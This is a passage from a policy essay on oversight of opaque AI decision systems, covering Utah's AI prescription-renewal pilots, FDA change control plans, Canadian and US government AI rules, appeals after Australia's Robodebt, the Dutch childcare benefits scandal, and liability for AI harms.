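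Doctronic would meet a 95% target on only one of the two counts. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked renewals that the first had wrongly approved. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Nolla has a stricter arrangement, in which two physicians must approve each prescription.

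Utah has tightened the Doctronic agreement since it began. Originally, the AI could move to the next stage after 250 renewals across all drugs, but its list covered about 190 drugs, so many of them might rarely have come up. Now it needs 250 renewals for each group of drugs. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric drugs and must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 cases, then reach 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Stricter targets make sense for these drugs because they can do more harm than an acne cream.

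In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, called for the pilot's suspension. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, but continuous review would cost nearly as much as ordinary care and, as the trials with doctors show, would still miss some errors. The case for the pilot also needs evidence of benefit. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious harm but did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

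Utah cannot waive federal law. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system analyzes images and deals directly with patients, so it would not qualify for the exemption for software that advises doctors.

Staged supervision best replaces an explanation when someone can soon see whether the output was right. Acne patients can see whether their skin improves and can message a physician if it doesn't. A benefits agency could copy Utah's stages, but it would still have to decide which refusals were wrong, and the stages would give a refused claimant nothing to use in an appeal.

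### Agreeing on updates in advance

The evidence from a pilot applies to the version of the model that was tested. An FDA-cleared device normally needs a new review if its maker changes it significantly, which discourages companies from fixing faults in an AI model as they find them. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

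Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the changes, give the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. The maker of a model that detects lung nodules might propose to retrain it on scans from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test data and require the new version to find at least 90% of nodules without raising more false alarms than the old one. If the new version failed, the maker could not release it under the plan.

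This partly answers the French judges' worry about algorithms that rewrite their own rules, because the regulator has approved the limits of any change. But a test of average performance can miss changes that matter to individuals. If the old and new versions each misread 50 scans in 1,000, they get the same score, even if the errors affect different patients. The new version may misread a scan that the old one read correctly, and nobody can tell the patient's doctor why. Manufacturers should report how many correct outputs an update turns into wrong ones, as well as the overall score.

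A company can also get a weak model through a test by trying many versions. Suppose it tests 20 retrained versions that are all slightly too weak, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A plan should therefore limit how often the company can reuse the same test data.

Change control plans do not deal with distribution shift, which can make a model less accurate even when nobody has changed it, so hospitals still have to monitor the model. If staff never learn whether its outputs were correct, they can at least watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in the share of scans the model flags.

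### Rules that tighten as the stakes rise

Canada and the United States both place more duties on government AI when more is at stake, but Canada requires explanations and the United States mostly requires testing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019, covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client "or a related assessment", so having an official sign off on the decision does not exempt a department.

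Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are usually easy to reverse. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. Under the 2023 text, the duties include:

- **Explanation:** departments must give people "a meaningful explanation" of "how and why the decision was made". For the lowest-impact systems, it is enough to publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact ones, anyone who is refused a benefit or service must receive an explanation with the decision.
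- **Human decision:** at Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.
- **Outside review:** above Level I, experts must review the system, and the department must publish their findings or a summary, unless it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.
- **Approval:** a department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and a committee of ministers, the Treasury Board, must approve a Level IV one.

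An opaque model can satisfy most of these duties. The duty to explain is the hard one to meet, but at the upper levels a person makes the decision and can give her reasons. If she simply followed a score, she has few reasons to give. The directive is therefore stricter on a benefits office that simply follows an opaque model than on one that consults it.

Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025 to make systems more transparent and strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Compliance with the earlier versions seems to have been patchy. In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than two dozen impact assessments. Many of those tools decide nothing about individuals,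 so the gap overstates the problem, but it is large enough to suggest that some departments did not complete the assessments they should have. Departments also fill in the assessment questionnaire themselves, and a lower impact level means less work for them.

The American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them and ensure that a person can intervene. Where appropriate, they must also offer the people affected "timely human review" and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

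The memorandum does not require an agency to explain an output. It describes how agencies without access to a system's code or model can test it by submitting cases and looking at the results. The 2024 memorandum it replaced had also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Without that notice, a claimant may never learn that there was a score they could question.

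There is little evidence on whether agencies comply. Under the 2024 rules, agencies identified a few hundred uses that could affect rights or safety, and obtained extra time to comply for most of them. The 2025 memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Its "principal basis" test leaves them some room to avoid the duties, because an agency can argue that a score was only one of several things its official considered.

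### A fresh decision without the model

An appeal can give a person nearly everything she would want from an explanation, if the official who hears it decides from the facts and gives their own reasons. Suppose a model refuses a disability claim, and an official who has not seen the score reads the medical reports, listens to the claimant and grants the benefit. It no longer matters to the claimant why the model refused her. If the official also refuses the claim, the claimant has reasons she can challenge in court.

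The official must do more than check the refusal for obvious mistakes, because without an explanation she has no reasoning to check. The agency also has to pay for her time, and should keep paying existing benefits until she decides, since a claimant who wins after eight months may already have lost her home.

Appeals that an official decides afresh, without the model, work much less well against a fault that affects many people. If a model wrongly refuses 2,000 valid claims and only 200 people appeal, 1,800 people still go without their money even if every appeal succeeds. The people who appeal probably have more time, confidence or help than those who don't. And because the official decides without the model, she has no reason to ask what is wrong with it.

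Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in this way, although its method was simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used annual tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It averaged each person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and properly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The government then demanded money that the person did not owe.

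In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where it might have lost publicly, and kept using the method against other people. It did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, after it had pursued more than 400,000 people. The tribunal had found a fault that anyone could understand, but each ruling settled only one person's debt.

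An agency can learn more from appeals if it looks at them together. Suppose people with diabetes make up 5% of claimants but 20% of those who win their appeals (40 of 200). This suggests that the model handles diabetes wrongly, even if nobody can find the error inside it. The agency should then stop using the model for people with diabetes and reopen their refused claims without waiting for them to appeal. An auditor or ombudsman should see the same figures because, as Robodebt showed, an agency may prefer not to act on them.

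### Letting a model help people but not refuse them

An institution can also let an opaque model grant a benefit or start an inquiry, but leave every refusal or penalty to a person. An official then gives reasons to anyone who is refused or penalized, and people who get what they asked for seldom need to know why. If the official decides independently, this removes most of the demand for explanations and still saves some time.

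Letting a model grant claims but not refuse them can still disadvantage the claimants it passes to officials. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 claims are valid, and the model correctly grants 3,000 of them. Officials decide the remaining 7,000, of which 1,000 are valid. The share of valid claims among those they decide has fallen from 40% to about 14%. An official who knows this has a statistical reason to be suspicious of everyone whose claim reaches her, because the model's failure to grant a claim is now evidence against the claimant.

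The agency can weaken this effect by sending officials a random sample of the claims that the model would have granted, without labeling them. The sample would also show how often the model grants invalid claims, which the agency needs to check because people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal.

Claimants whom the model passes over may also suffer from the delay. If it recognizes valid claims mainly from digital hospital records, people whose clinics keep paper files will wait months while others with the same illness are paid in a day. With an explanation, they would have known to get their records scanned. The agency can guarantee a maximum wait and compare waiting times between groups, but it has to think of the right groups to compare. A one-sided rule is impossible when there isn't enough of something for everyone, because a model that gives one patient the last dialysis machine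 also denies it to the next.

Inquiries are a harder case, because being investigated is itself a burden. The imaginary fraud detector flagged 495 honest people along with 95 frauds. If each inquiry takes five hours of a person's time, honest people lose about 26 hours for every fraud the agency finds. They may also lose sleep, or their neighbors' trust. This burden may be acceptable if the agency only asks for a bank statement, but not if it stops people's payments while it investigates.

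The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff received no information about why an application had a high risk score, and the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Although the model only started inquiries, being chosen could ruin a family, because the authority could suspend payments during an investigation and demanded large repayments from many parents over small errors.

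An agency that uses a model in this way should therefore keep paying people until it has evidence of its own, and limit how often it investigates the same person. It should also choose some of its inquiries at random. Random inquiries reveal fraud that the model misses, and they give officials less reason to assume that everyone whose file reaches them is guilty.

Even with these safeguards, the system is not fair to everyone. If two people commit the same fraud, the agency may catch only the one whose street the model associates with fraud. The evidence against her justifies her penalty, but she can complain that others who did the same were not caught. That complaint is unlikely to succeed unless she can show that the agency selected her on a ground the law forbids, which is difficult when nobody knows why the model flagged her.

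### Paying for mistakes

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to prove that another person was careless. That is difficult when the injury involves an opaque model, because she may be unable to identify anything the developer should have done differently. Under strict liability, the company has to pay even if it was careful. She has to prove only that the product or activity harmed her and, in some cases, that it was defective.

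Requiring companies to compensate everyone their AI models harm gives them a reason to find errors, even if nobody can explain the errors or understand the models. Suppose a medical model harms one patient in 1,000, at an average cost of $50,000. The company would pay $50 per patient, averaged over all patients, so it would save money by spending less than $25 per patient on any test or safeguard that halved the rate of harm.

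From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that expressly covers software. The injured person still has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and she can show that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. The manufacturer, which chose to sell an opaque product, then has to prove otherwise. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, so it does not help someone whose only loss is a loan or benefit that she should have received.

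According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, every prescription in the state's pilots is issued under a physician's license, patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies must either carry insurance that covers harm from the AI or set aside their own funds. These rules ensure that patients have someone to sue and that there is money to pay them. But malpractice claims generally depend on fault, and a physician who properly audited 10% of the prescriptions may not be at fault for one she never saw. Strict liability would make the company pay for such harm without proof of fault, but it would also make the app somewhat more expensive.

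Compensation depends on people knowing that a model has harmed them. A patient will notice a bad reaction to a cream, but one whose cancer a model missed may blame bad luck, and a rejected applicant may believe she deserved the rejection. An institution could help by searching its records after it discovers a fault and paying affected people who have not claimed.

Having to pay compensation is also a weaker incentive for a government, because the money comes from taxpayers. In 2020 Australia agreed to refund the people whom Robodebt had wrongly charged and to add A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 each. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Neither payment could make up for the years in which people were treated as cheats. A claimant also can't tell from a payment whether the agency has found the fault. If the agency keeps using a model that nobody can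 explain, she can't know whether it will get her case wrong again.
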